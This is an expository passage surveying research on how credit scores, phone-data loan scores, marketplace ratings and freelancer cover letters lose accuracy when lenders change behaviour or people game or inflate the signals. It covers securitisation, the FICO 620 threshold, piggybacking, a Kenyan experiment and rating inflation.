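For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year to all earlier loans, which reduced the error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006. Adding the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan reduced the error further, to 4.9 and 6.1 points. No forecaster could have known those price changes in advance. Even without them, the refitted model used information unavailable at the time, since in 2006 nobody yet knew how many of the 2005 loans would default within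 two years.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question whether securitisation is the main cause of the models' errors. They fitted a model to each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and used it to predict defaults for each of the other years. A model fitted to 2006 loans underestimated defaults on home-purchase loans from 2007 by 37%, while one fitted to 2007 loans overestimated defaults on those from 2015 by 363%. The errors continued after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. A model fitted to purchase loans from 2009 overestimated defaults for 2015 by 42%, even when given the actual later house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression.

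Kiefer and Mayock argue that the relationship between the signals and later events, such as falling house prices or lost income, changes with the economy. In 2007, borrowing more than 99% of a home's value, rather than less than 60%, raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points. In 2016, the increase was about 1 point. An operator tracking outcomes would see this signal lose nearly all its weight even though nobody had gamed it.

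Their results make it hard to blame securitisation for every error, but they don't rule out that screening declined before 2008. A changing economy produces errors in both directions, whereas less screening leads to underestimates of default, especially for borrowers with little information on record. Rajan and colleagues found that pattern. Borrowers with full and with little documentation lived largely in the same areas, so local house prices are unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, unless poorly documented borrowers were more sensitive to falling prices.

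The two explanations call for different remedies. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting a logistic regression to loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made it more stable. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may make the problem worse, because it mixes loans from before and after lenders changed their behaviour. The operator of a reputation system therefore needs to know why a signal has weakened before deciding which old data to keep.

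### The dispute over a score of 620

Many lenders treated applicants with FICO scores just above and just below 620 differently, although one point reflects almost no difference in a person's credit record. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) used this threshold to test whether selling loans made lenders careless. They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily if the score was at least 620. Borrowers just above the threshold defaulted more often than those just below, though they should have defaulted about as often or slightly less if lenders had screened everyone equally well. An earlier version of the paper (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) put the difference at around 20% for loans with similar terms and recorded risks. The researchers concluded that lenders had screened less where loans were easier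 to sell.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, instead trace the threshold to guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In the 1990s the two companies told lenders to use credit score cutoffs to decide how carefully to examine an application, and lenders built these cutoffs into their software. If lenders examined applicants with a score of 619 more carefully than those with 620, borrowers with 620 would default more often even if both kinds of loan were equally easy to sell.

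The test is whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above the threshold. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitised loans, so it could not show this. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, and again at 660, but the share of loans sold did not. The jumps continued in 2008 and 2009, when private firms had stopped securitising mortgages.

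Keys and colleagues replied that only private buyers used the 620 rule, and that combining their loans with those bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had hidden the jump in sales. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the two markets overlapped. In their sample of loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, at least 18% had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults without a jump in sales among larger loans, which only private buyers could purchase.

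Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument, and the jump at 620 is not good evidence that securitisation weakened screening. Securitisation could still have weakened screening elsewhere. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and bank-held loans and found that it did for subprime loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman had objected when the earlier work studied such loans separately, because how much documentation a lender demands is itself part of screening.

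Both sides agree that lenders examined applicants above the threshold less carefully, and that these applicants defaulted more often as a result. A borrower with a score of 620 was a worse risk than one with 619 because of how lenders used the score.

### Renting a place on a stranger's credit card

Borrowers can also artificially raise their own credit scores. Rajan and colleagues considered whether this explained the model's errors. They expected an artificially raised score to fall again soon, so they used another dataset to track borrowers' scores after they got their loans. High scores were more likely to fall within a year, but the model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores. Manipulation by borrowers therefore looks like a poor explanation for the errors, although the test would miss any manipulation with a lasting effect.

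One such trick exploits a rule that was meant to help married women. A credit card holder can name an authorised user, who may use the account without being liable for the debt. Since 1975 lenders have had to report an account to the credit bureaus under the name of any spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider that account when the spouse applies for credit. In practice they report all authorised users without identifying the spouses. The user's credit record shows the account's full history, including the years before that person was added.

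In 2007, companies began to sell this benefit to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer pays a fee, and the company passes part of it to a cardholder with a good record, who adds the customer as an authorised user. The customer never receives the card or account number. This is gaming in the strict sense because it raises the customer's score without improving their ability to repay.

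In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), Avery, Brevoort and Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how much a customer's score could rise. They took 232,467 real credit records from 2003 and added to each an account with a spotless history since 1987, a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance. They then recalculated the scores with a model they had built to resemble commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, so a gain of 20 points means overtaking a fifth of the population.

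The average gain was 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9, and those with no more than two accounts rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers became near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. Missed payments were harder to hide, and only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies became near-prime. These figures are close to the most a customer could gain from one account, since Avery and colleagues chose an exceptionally good one. They don't measure how many people rented accounts or how many of those later defaulted.

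Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight in its 2008 model. Avery and colleagues tested a stricter option by refitting their model without these accounts. They measured how well the model separated good from bad borrowers, using the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. The gap fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also had the most to gain from renting an authorised-user account. The data predate the rental companies, so the test measured how well mostly genuine accounts predicted repayment. Genuine and rented accounts look alike in the records, so a lower weight also penalises a spouse or student who really does share a family's finances.

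A lower weight makes piggybacking less profitable, but it would not have addressed the lenders' behaviour. In that case the scores were genuine, but the loan officer's knowledge of the applicant had disappeared.

### Mortgage scoring in 2025 and 2026

Most mortgage lenders did not switch to the 2008 model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continued to require older versions of the FICO score, which give authorised-user accounts full weight. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a competing score, instead. Avery and colleagues reported in 2010 that VantageScore ignored authorised-user accounts at that time. But while lenders can still choose the older FICO versions, a rented account can raise the score on a mortgage application.

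Changing the credit score does little to recover lost soft information, because a credit history does not show whether someone is about to lose a job. Since 2014, lenders have had to verify most borrowers' income or assets, which addresses the problem more directly by recording some of what a careful loan officer would have found out. However, Kiefer and Mayock report that in 2016 and 2017 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting automated estimates of some homes' values in place of full appraisals.

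The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also requires lenders or securitisers to keep a 5% interest in the mortgages they securitise, though many mortgages are exempt. In the 100-applicant example, a lender that kept 5% of every loan would avoid only $14,000 of losses by rejecting the 20 risky applicants, and screening would still cost $50,000.

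## A phone-data experiment in Kenya that measured the cost of faking each signal

Lenders can score people by how they use their phones in places where few borrowers have a formal credit history. Digital credit apps, which make small loans over the phone, record when a user calls, texts or charges the battery. A model fitted to past repayments turns these records into a score. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Phone habits are much easier to change than a record of mortgage payments. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

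In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how hard such signals are to fake and used those measurements to choose a score's weights. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), they re-estimated the costs of faking and revised some of the earlier results.

### Paying people to change their phone habits

In 2019 the researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. These included the timing of calls and texts, battery levels and locations, but not what anyone said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead predicted things such as participants' income, marital status and performance on a reasoning test. Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change in phone use in response to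 these scores was gaming.

Phone use predicted most of these traits only weakly. Ten features together explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and about as much of the variation in who scored above the median on the test. A few targets, such as an index of calls and texts in a participant's first week, were much easier to predict because they came from the phone records themselves.

Each week, participants opened the app to see an offer. In control weeks they earned the same whatever they did. In other weeks the app paid them to change one behaviour, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers picked the behaviour and the rate at random, and occasionally deducted money instead of paying it.

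Raising the payment by one cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while raising it by one cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people on average. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but participants clearly responded to the offers overall. Paying for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

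### From payments to costs of faking

Björkegren and colleagues turn these responses into costs by assuming that each further change in behaviour costs more than the last. A person's natural behaviour is x, a list with one number for each signal. The score is α + β′x, where α is a constant and β′x is the sum of the signals, each multiplied by its weight in β. Changing the signals by amounts a costs ½a′Ca, where C is a table of costs. For a single signal this is ½ca², so faking twice as much costs four times as much.

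If the score is paid out in money, the person chooses a to maximise

α + β′(x + a) − ½a′Ca.

The person fakes until the marginal gain, β, equals the marginal cost, Ca. So a = C⁻¹β, and behaviour moves from x to x + C⁻¹β. With one signal the change is β/c, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

The researchers could estimate c because they set β themselves and observed the change. If a payment of one cent per text produces 29 extra texts, c is 1/29, or about 0.035. The table shows how much money and effort a typical participant would need to add 20 to each signal in a week, based on the estimates of c.

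| Signal | c | Cost of adding 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | $0.07 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | $0.07 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | $0.96 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | $2.22 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | $12.08 |

Incoming calls are harder to fake than outgoing ones, presumably because somebody else has to make them. Texts received are almost as easy to fake as texts sent, perhaps because friends reply.

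The largest estimates shouldn't be taken literally. For time spent within 500 metres of the research centre's office, c came out at 184 billion, although every participant had travelled there to enrol. The estimation method pushes cost estimates upwards when the data are weak, so this figure probably means only that participants didn't measurably respond to the offer.

Faking was also easier for some people than for others. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than the rest. Including differences that the survey didn't explain, someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. In the 2020 version, this ratio was 2.5. People differed most on the signals that were easiest to fake on average.

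The quadratic formula fitted reasonably well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, though less when the app deducted money. The researchers could not measure precisely how faking one signal affects the cost of faking another, so they assumed it has no effect.

### Choosing weights that allow for faking

As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a single deduction corrects the scores only if everyone inflates theirs equally. Björkegren and colleagues therefore give each person i a faking ability γᵢ, which divides that person's costs. Behaviour moves to x + γᵢC⁻¹β, and the operator chooses α and β to minimise the average of

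(y − α − β′(x + γᵢC⁻¹β))²,

where y is the outcome. Ordinary regression leaves out the term with γᵢ. When faking ability is unrelated to the outcome and to natural behaviour, this average equals the ordinary error plus the variance of γ times (β′C⁻¹β)². The second part grows quickly with the weight on any signal that is cheap to fake.

A lender sets loan limits using two unrelated signals, texts sent and calls received, each measured in standard deviations from the average. In honest data, the right limit rises by exactly $5 for each unit of texts and $4 for each unit of calls. Half the applicants can't fake either signal. For the other half, adding *a* units of texts costs *a*²/4 dollars, adding *a* units of calls costs *a*² dollars, and a dollar of credit is worth a dollar.

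With weights of 5 and 4, the fakers add 10 units of texts and 2 units of calls, which raises their limits by $58. The lender can deduct the average increase of $29 from everyone, but then every limit is wrong by $29. The best weights are 1 and 2. Fakers then add only 2 units of texts and 1 unit of calls, which raises their limits by $4, or by $2 after the lender deducts the new average increase. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $4.90, mostly because the weights are now too low to reflect honest differences between applicants.

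Texts predict better than calls but get half the weight because they are cheaper to fake. They are still worth using. If the lender drops texts and chooses the best weight for calls alone, the typical error is $5.44, and if it ignores both signals, the typical error is $6.40.

Refitting the weights to new data would undo this solution. At weights of 1 and 2, people fake so little that a regression on the new data gives weights of about 1.9 and 2.4. If the lender adopts those weights, people fake more and the typical error rises to $6.14. In a simulation with three signals, Björkegren and colleagues found that refitting to the latest data kept alternating between high and low weights on the most fakeable signal. The average squared error was over 1,000 even after 1,000 rounds, compared with 6.9 for the robust rule. With refitting to all the data collected so far, the error settled at 7.2.

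The method also needs less outcome data than Shavit and colleagues' algorithm, which needs the final outcome after every rule change. The operator needs outcomes only from a period before anyone had a reason to fake signals, and can then measure in a week how people respond to a payment.

### Accuracy with secret and published rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either a robust rule for guessing the trait or an ordinary one fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful signals. Some participants knew only which trait the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the rule in words and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

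Each rule used at most three signals so that people could read it on a small screen. The ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 cents per text received, and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which were harder to fake, and deducted 0.12 cents for each.

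The researchers compared each payment with what the person should have received based on their true trait. For example, people above the median on the reasoning test should have received $10, and the rest nothing. The results below combine all the traits.

| Typical error in payments | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to fake | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants did not know the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
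| Participants knew the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants knew the rule, the robust version reduced the error by 51 cents, or 11%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 19 cents, based on fewer than 100 weekly observations per rule, and could easily be due to chance. When participants did not know the rule, the two versions did about equally well.

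Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching from the secret ordinary rule to a published robust one would raise error by 9%, the figure Björkegren and colleagues emphasise. The secret robust rule was slightly more accurate than the secret ordinary one, so publishing the robust rule raised its error by 11%.

An operator can estimate this cost before it publishes anything. Using only the first part of the experiment, the model predicted an error of $4.02 for the published robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. It was much less accurate for the published ordinary rule, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. The estimates are therefore better for choosing between rules than for forecasting a particular rule's error.

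### How long secrecy lasts

Participants who didn't know the rule were bad at guessing it. About 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, compared with 26% among participants who had seen the formula. In the income challenge, participants who hadn't seen the formula sent more texts and made fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

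The experiment gave participants little opportunity to work out the secret rules. Each offer lasted about a week, and anyone who had seen the formula for a trait never received a secret offer for the same trait. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to compare how the lender treated different patterns of use. An operator may not notice that people have worked out a secret rule until it has lost money. The robust rule helps guard against such losses, and it did no worse than the ordinary rule while both were secret.

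One check casts some doubt on the benefit of secrecy. An appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) repeats the comparison without participants whom the app had previously paid to change a signal in the rule. The published robust rule still had a lower error than the published ordinary rule, $4.11 against $4.68, but the ordinary rule's error was higher, at $5.12, when it was kept secret. The standard error is 45 cents, so this doesn't show that publication helps, but it makes it less certain that publishing the ordinary rule worsens its performance by 23%.

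Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. But operators can't always keep such formulas secret, because European data protection law requires them to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

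### How far the results apply to lending

The 11% improvement is probably larger than an operator should expect on a typical target. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose traits for which the ordinary and robust rules differed. Several traits were also so hard to predict that faking could not reduce accuracy much. On the reasoning test, the ordinary rule had a typical error of $4.97 on honest data, while paying everybody $5 would give an error of about $5.

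Dropping the signals that are easiest to fake may work nearly as well in practice as using the robust rule, although the operator still has to find out which signals those are. In simulations based on the measured costs, the published ordinary rule for income has an error of $3.88 and the robust rule $3.59. An ordinary rule limited to the harder-to-fake half of the signals has an error of $3.60. For the reasoning test, all three errors are within two cents of each other.

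A survey might be able to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour without an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online crowdworkers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, a robust rule based on the survey reduced the simulated error for income to $3.64, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement that the experiment made possible, but it made no difference for the reasoning test.

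Average payouts were between $3 and $4 a week, not far below the typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, which was about $4.80. A loan is worth as much as a payout of the same size to a borrower who intends to default, but much less to one who intends to repay. Larger loans would make more faking worthwhile, and someone who can borrow repeatedly has more reason to learn the rule than a participant with a one-week offer.

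Measured costs also go out of date. To anticipate this, the researchers held focus groups on the easiest ways to fake each signal and discussed the methods with participants when they joined, but this can't cover tools that don't exist yet. Suppose that, in the two-signal example, a new service calls its customers, making incoming calls as cheap to fake as texts. With weights of 1 and 2, fakers now raise their limits by $10. Even after the lender adjusts the deduction, the typical error is $6.71, worse than if it had ignored both signals. Smaller mistakes in the cost estimates are less serious. In a simulation in the 2020 version, a robust rule that overestimated costs by a factor of two had an average squared error of 10.8, compared with 1.9 for the correct costs and 3,961 for ordinary regression.

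The most important difference between the experiment and lending is what is being predicted. The researchers predicted traits they already knew for every participant, whereas a lender predicts repayment and observes it only for people who receive loans. Some signals may also help to cause repayment. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people said that qualifying for larger digital loans was one of their main reasons for saving in mobile money accounts, and those savings could make a loan easier to repay. Because the method treats every response to a score as faking, it could give savings too little weight even if rewarding them made borrowers more reliable.

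Under any published rule, people who find faking difficult lose out to those who find it easy. In the two-signal example, applicants who can't fake get limits that are $29 too low on average with the ordinary weights and $2 too low with the robust ones. But the robust method does not always help them. If the people the operator wants to accept find faking easier, the method tends to put more weight on fakeable signals, because faking is then evidence that someone is worth accepting, as education is in Spence's model. A lender whose technically skilled customers repaid more often might reward them for gaming the score, while equally reliable borrowers without those skills lost out.

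Competition could also make robust weights hard to maintain. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik distinguish operators that can commit to a rule, such as Google with its search results, from competitive markets such as lending. A lender that holds its weights at 1 and 2 produces data in which weights of 1.9 and 2.4 fit better, and a rival can use those weights to pick out the better borrowers. If other lenders adopt the rival's weights, faking increases and every lender's score becomes less accurate. A marketplace that controls its own ranking doesn't face this pressure, so it can keep a low weight on a signal that still looks useful more easily than a lender can.

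## Star ratings, private feedback and cover letters in online marketplaces

A marketplace may control its ranking, but most of its signals come from users, who have their own reasons for what they report. On eBay, this made nearly every seller look excellent. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) reports that the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. A seller with 98% positive ratings was therefore in the bottom tenth on the site, though few buyers would guess this.

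### Retaliation and silence on eBay

Until 2008, an eBay seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return. Buyers who expected this had a reason to leave a positive rating or none at all. eBay then stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively, so buyers could criticize sellers honestly without risking a negative rating in return.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied whether sellers behaved differently after eBay's 2008 change. They used a second set of more detailed ratings of sellers by buyers, a system that eBay had left unchanged. eBay published these scores only as moving averages, so a seller could not tell which buyer had given a low one. Sellers who had scored lower than others before the change tended to get better scores after it, although they still lagged behind. Low scorers often move towards the average by chance, but Filippas and colleagues report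 that Klein's team also found an increase in buyer satisfaction. Saeedi likewise observed that the marketplace's overall quality improved once sellers could no longer retaliate.

Ending retaliation did not make disappointed buyers speak up. A negative rating takes time to write and mostly helps strangers, and buyers complained to eBay much more often than they rated a seller negatively. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis therefore treated silence as information. They defined a seller's effective percent positive as

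positive ratings ÷ all transactions,

where the transactions include those that nobody rated.

Suppose two sellers each have 198 positive ratings and 2 negative ones, so both show 99% positive. The first has made 250 sales and the second 400. The first has an effective percent positive of 79.2%, while the second has only 49.5% because half of its buyers left no rating.

Some buyers leave no rating for reasons other than dissatisfaction. They may not bother to rate a $3 phone case, for example. To test whether effective percent positive reflected quality, Nosko and Tadelis tracked whether buyers came back to eBay. They counted purchases from any seller, not just the same one, because a buyer who has one bad purchase may blame eBay as a whole. Buyers who had bought from sellers with a higher effective percent positive were more likely to buy on eBay again.

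Careful buyers might both choose better sellers and stay longer, so this correlation could be misleading. Nosko and Tadelis also ran a randomised experiment in which eBay's search results placed sellers with a high effective percent positive nearer the top for some buyers. Those buyers were more likely to return than buyers who saw the usual ranking.

Sellers could not see the measure, so they had no reason to game it. If eBay published it, the seller with 400 sales could send the 200 silent buyers a reminder and a discount code. If 100 of them left a positive rating, the seller's effective percent positive would rise from 49.5% to 74.5% without any change in service. Sellers who already pay for reviews would also have a reason to buy more.

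Complaints are harder to game in this way. In *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis examined messages that eBay buyers sent to sellers after paying. They assumed that such a message often means something has gone wrong, especially if it contains words associated with bad experiences. The share of negative messages a seller received predicted whether the seller's buyers would stop buying on eBay.

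A buyer who writes to a seller usually wants something, such as a refund or a missing part, and will write whether or not the message helps other buyers. A seller can reduce complaints by improving the service, for example by sending the right part in the first place. But the seller could also ask buyers to phone instead, so eBay would have to watch for sellers whose messages drop suddenly while their refunds continue.

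### Rising scores for freelancers

Filippas and colleagues studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. Employers and freelancers rate each other at the end of a contract. The platform reveals both ratings at the same time, or after 14 days if only one side has left a rating, so neither side can retaliate for a bad rating by leaving one in return.

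The average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing site and a competing labour market.

The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars between the first and last quarters of the data, which may reflect better work, more generous rating, or both. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues used employers' written comments as another measure of their satisfaction. They trained a model to predict stars from the comments in the first quarter, then applied it to later comments. For the last quarter, the model predicted an average of only 4.25 stars. About 68% of the increase was therefore rating inflation, meaning that employers gave higher scores without being more satisfied. The estimate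 was 57% with a model trained on a larger set of later comments.

These figures could be too low, because comments can become inflated as well: work once called "good" may now be called "great". They could also be too high. Short comments are only a rough guide to satisfaction, so a model trained on them will predict scores close to the average from its training period. If workers really improve, its predictions will rise too little, and part of the improvement will be mistaken for inflation.

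Filippas and colleagues also measured inflation without a predictive model, using 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from comments written in 2008 and 2015. The later sentences came with ratings 0.11 stars higher on average, about half of the total rise of 0.21 stars between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to the 2020 version of the paper. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards. The exact share is uncertain, but inflation was substantial by every method.

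### What employers said in private

In April 2013, the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. The table shows how often employers who gave each private answer also gave a public rating above 4.75 stars.

| Would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Of these, publicly gave more than 4.75 stars |
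|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Among employers who would definitely not rehire a worker, more than a quarter gave that worker at least four stars in public. Employers who were satisfied in private almost never gave a bad public rating.

The table also shows that the public ratings still had some value. Employers who wouldn't rehire the worker gave only about 5% of the ratings above 4.75 stars, but about 57% of the ratings at or below that level. A rating of 4.75 or lower was therefore strong evidence of a disappointed employer. But four-fifths of all ratings were above 4.75, so an employer choosing among workers with such high ratings learned very little from their stars.

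In June 2014, the platform changed the private question to a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public rating for the same contracts rose slightly. Employers were rating more generously in public even though they were becoming less satisfied. This is better evidence of inflation than the comments, although it covers a much shorter period.

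Filippas and colleagues also checked whether ratings had become worse at telling workers apart. Differences between workers explained about 68% of the variation in ratings in 2007 and 30% in 2016. This calculation assumes that workers' true quality varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If the worst workers had left the platform, ratings would have bunched together even with every employer rating honestly.

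### Why disappointed employers give good ratings

In a platform survey, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating. Workers cannot answer with a bad rating, but they can complain, refuse further work or make the employer feel guilty. Filippas and colleagues represent all of this as a share of the harm that the rating does to the worker. An employer with a failed job gives an honest rating only if

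b > cΔw,

where b is the value the employer places on honesty, Δw is the pay the worker loses because of a bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss that the employer feels.

Suppose half of all workers complete 90% of their jobs and the other half complete 50%. A completed job is worth $100, and employers pay each worker the job's expected value, judging only by the worker's latest rating. If everybody rates honestly, workers with a good rating earn about $76 and those with a bad one earn about $57, so a bad rating costs the worker about $19. An employer who feels a tenth of this loss, or about $1.90, and values honesty at $1.50 will give a good rating even after a failed job.

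As more disappointed employers leave good ratings, a good rating means less and workers earn less from having one. With these numbers, the market settles when 37% of disappointed employers rate honestly. At that point, 89% of ratings are good, though only 70% of jobs succeed.

Filippas and colleagues suggest that scores keep rising for years because a given low score does more damage as other employers become more generous. If most workers have five stars, four stars looks like a warning, so employers become reluctant to give four. The researchers' formal model doesn't reproduce this spiral, which requires middling scores that can come to be seen as bad. The model has only good and bad ratings, and the cost of a bad one falls as dishonesty spreads, from $19 to $15 in the example.

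The model does help explain why ratings of films and other products are usually more spread out than ratings of freelancers. A viewer who gives a film two stars doesn't have to face anyone afterwards, and one more rating hardly affects the studio. A freelancer has few ratings, and each one can determine whether the next employer gets in touch.

### Publishing the private scores

The private scores looked like a solution, so in March 2015 the platform began to show workers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so that workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score.

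Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Filippas and colleagues measured the gap between the actual private scores and those predicted from the comments. In their preferred estimate, the gap jumped by 0.07 points on the ten-point scale and then grew by 0.011 points a month, for a total of about 0.2 points in the first year. The average private score was already about 9.1, so at this rate it would reach the maximum in about seven years, though growth would probably slow before then, as it did with the public ratings.

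Employers had little to fear from workers who could not identify them, so the 2020 version of the paper concludes that employers inflated their scores mainly to avoid damaging workers' prospects. Another explanation is that workers now had a reason to ask for a high private score, and some employers may have agreed out of politeness. In either case, anonymity did not prevent inflation. Filippas and colleagues also cite research on Airbnb, where revealing both sides' reviews simultaneously reduced the share of five-star ratings by less than two percentage points.

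A hidden signal can therefore become less informative once it affects the person being scored, even if that person fakes nothing. The loss was gradual, and a change of 0.2 points in a year would leave the platform time to use the private scores before they became uninformative. The platform could also have kept the scores off profiles and used them only in its ranking, as eBay did with the effective percent positive. That would slow the decline, but employers who learned that their scores affected the ranking would have the same reason to score kindly.

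The platform could instead ask a random 5% of employers the private question, never use their answers to score, rank or display individual workers, and compare those answers with the public ratings each quarter. This would show how fast the ratings were inflating and which other signals still predicted satisfaction. Most workers wouldn't get a private score, but the employers who answered would have no reason to protect anyone, as long as they believed their answers wouldn't affect individual workers.

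### Cover letters before and after language models

Employers look for signals beyond star ratings because new freelancers have no ratings and experienced ones may have the same five stars as everybody else. One such signal is the cover letter, a short proposal that workers send when they apply for a job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied these proposals on Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelancing platforms. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own tool, which writes a proposal with one click for workers with certain paid subscriptions.

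Galdin and Silbert measured how well each letter fitted the job by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job details, understood the job's goal and avoided stock phrases. The other four were about general quality, such as grammar, tone and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a letter almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero on them. The researchers then scaled the total to a range of 0 to 18.

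On a small sample, the model's scores agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores agreed with each other. The researchers also used click data to measure the time between each worker's opening the job post and applying, which averaged only 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT.

Workers who spent longer on their letters tailored them better, and Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern when they compared letters by the same worker. Before ChatGPT, applicants with the highest-scoring letters won jobs nearly four times as often as the average applicant.

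Galdin and Silbert put a dollar value on a letter by calculating how much a worker would have to lower their bid to raise the chance of being hired by the same amount. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the period after 26 March 2024. The dollar figures are based only on applications that the employer probably looked at.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score (0–18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
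| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion per letter point | 1.74 points | −0.01 points |

Scores varied more in the later period, so the fall in the value of letters is larger than it looks. Each point on the 18-point scale went from being worth roughly $9.20 to $3.30, a fall of about two-thirds. The timing suggests that language models were responsible. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30–40%. This effect began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and was about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool.

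Letters written with the platform's tool scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the earlier average. The ones that took longer to write scored lower, perhaps because some workers edited the draft and made it less thorough. A high score was therefore no longer evidence of an applicant's effort, and it was by showing effort that the letters had met Spence's condition for an informative signal.

Machine-written letters varied, and the scores were more spread out than before. Employers could still tell better letters from worse ones, but they could infer less about the worker from the difference. Applicants used the platform's tool for about 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release. Galdin and Silbert could not see who used ChatGPT or another outside tool, so the total share of machine-written letters was probably higher.

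### Letters and completed work

The last row of the table shows the outcome test. Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that scored three points higher raised the chance that a hired worker would complete the job with a five-star rating by about 5 percentage points. After March 2024, it made no measurable difference. The later estimate is based on fewer hired workers (1,659, compared with 8,185), but it is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

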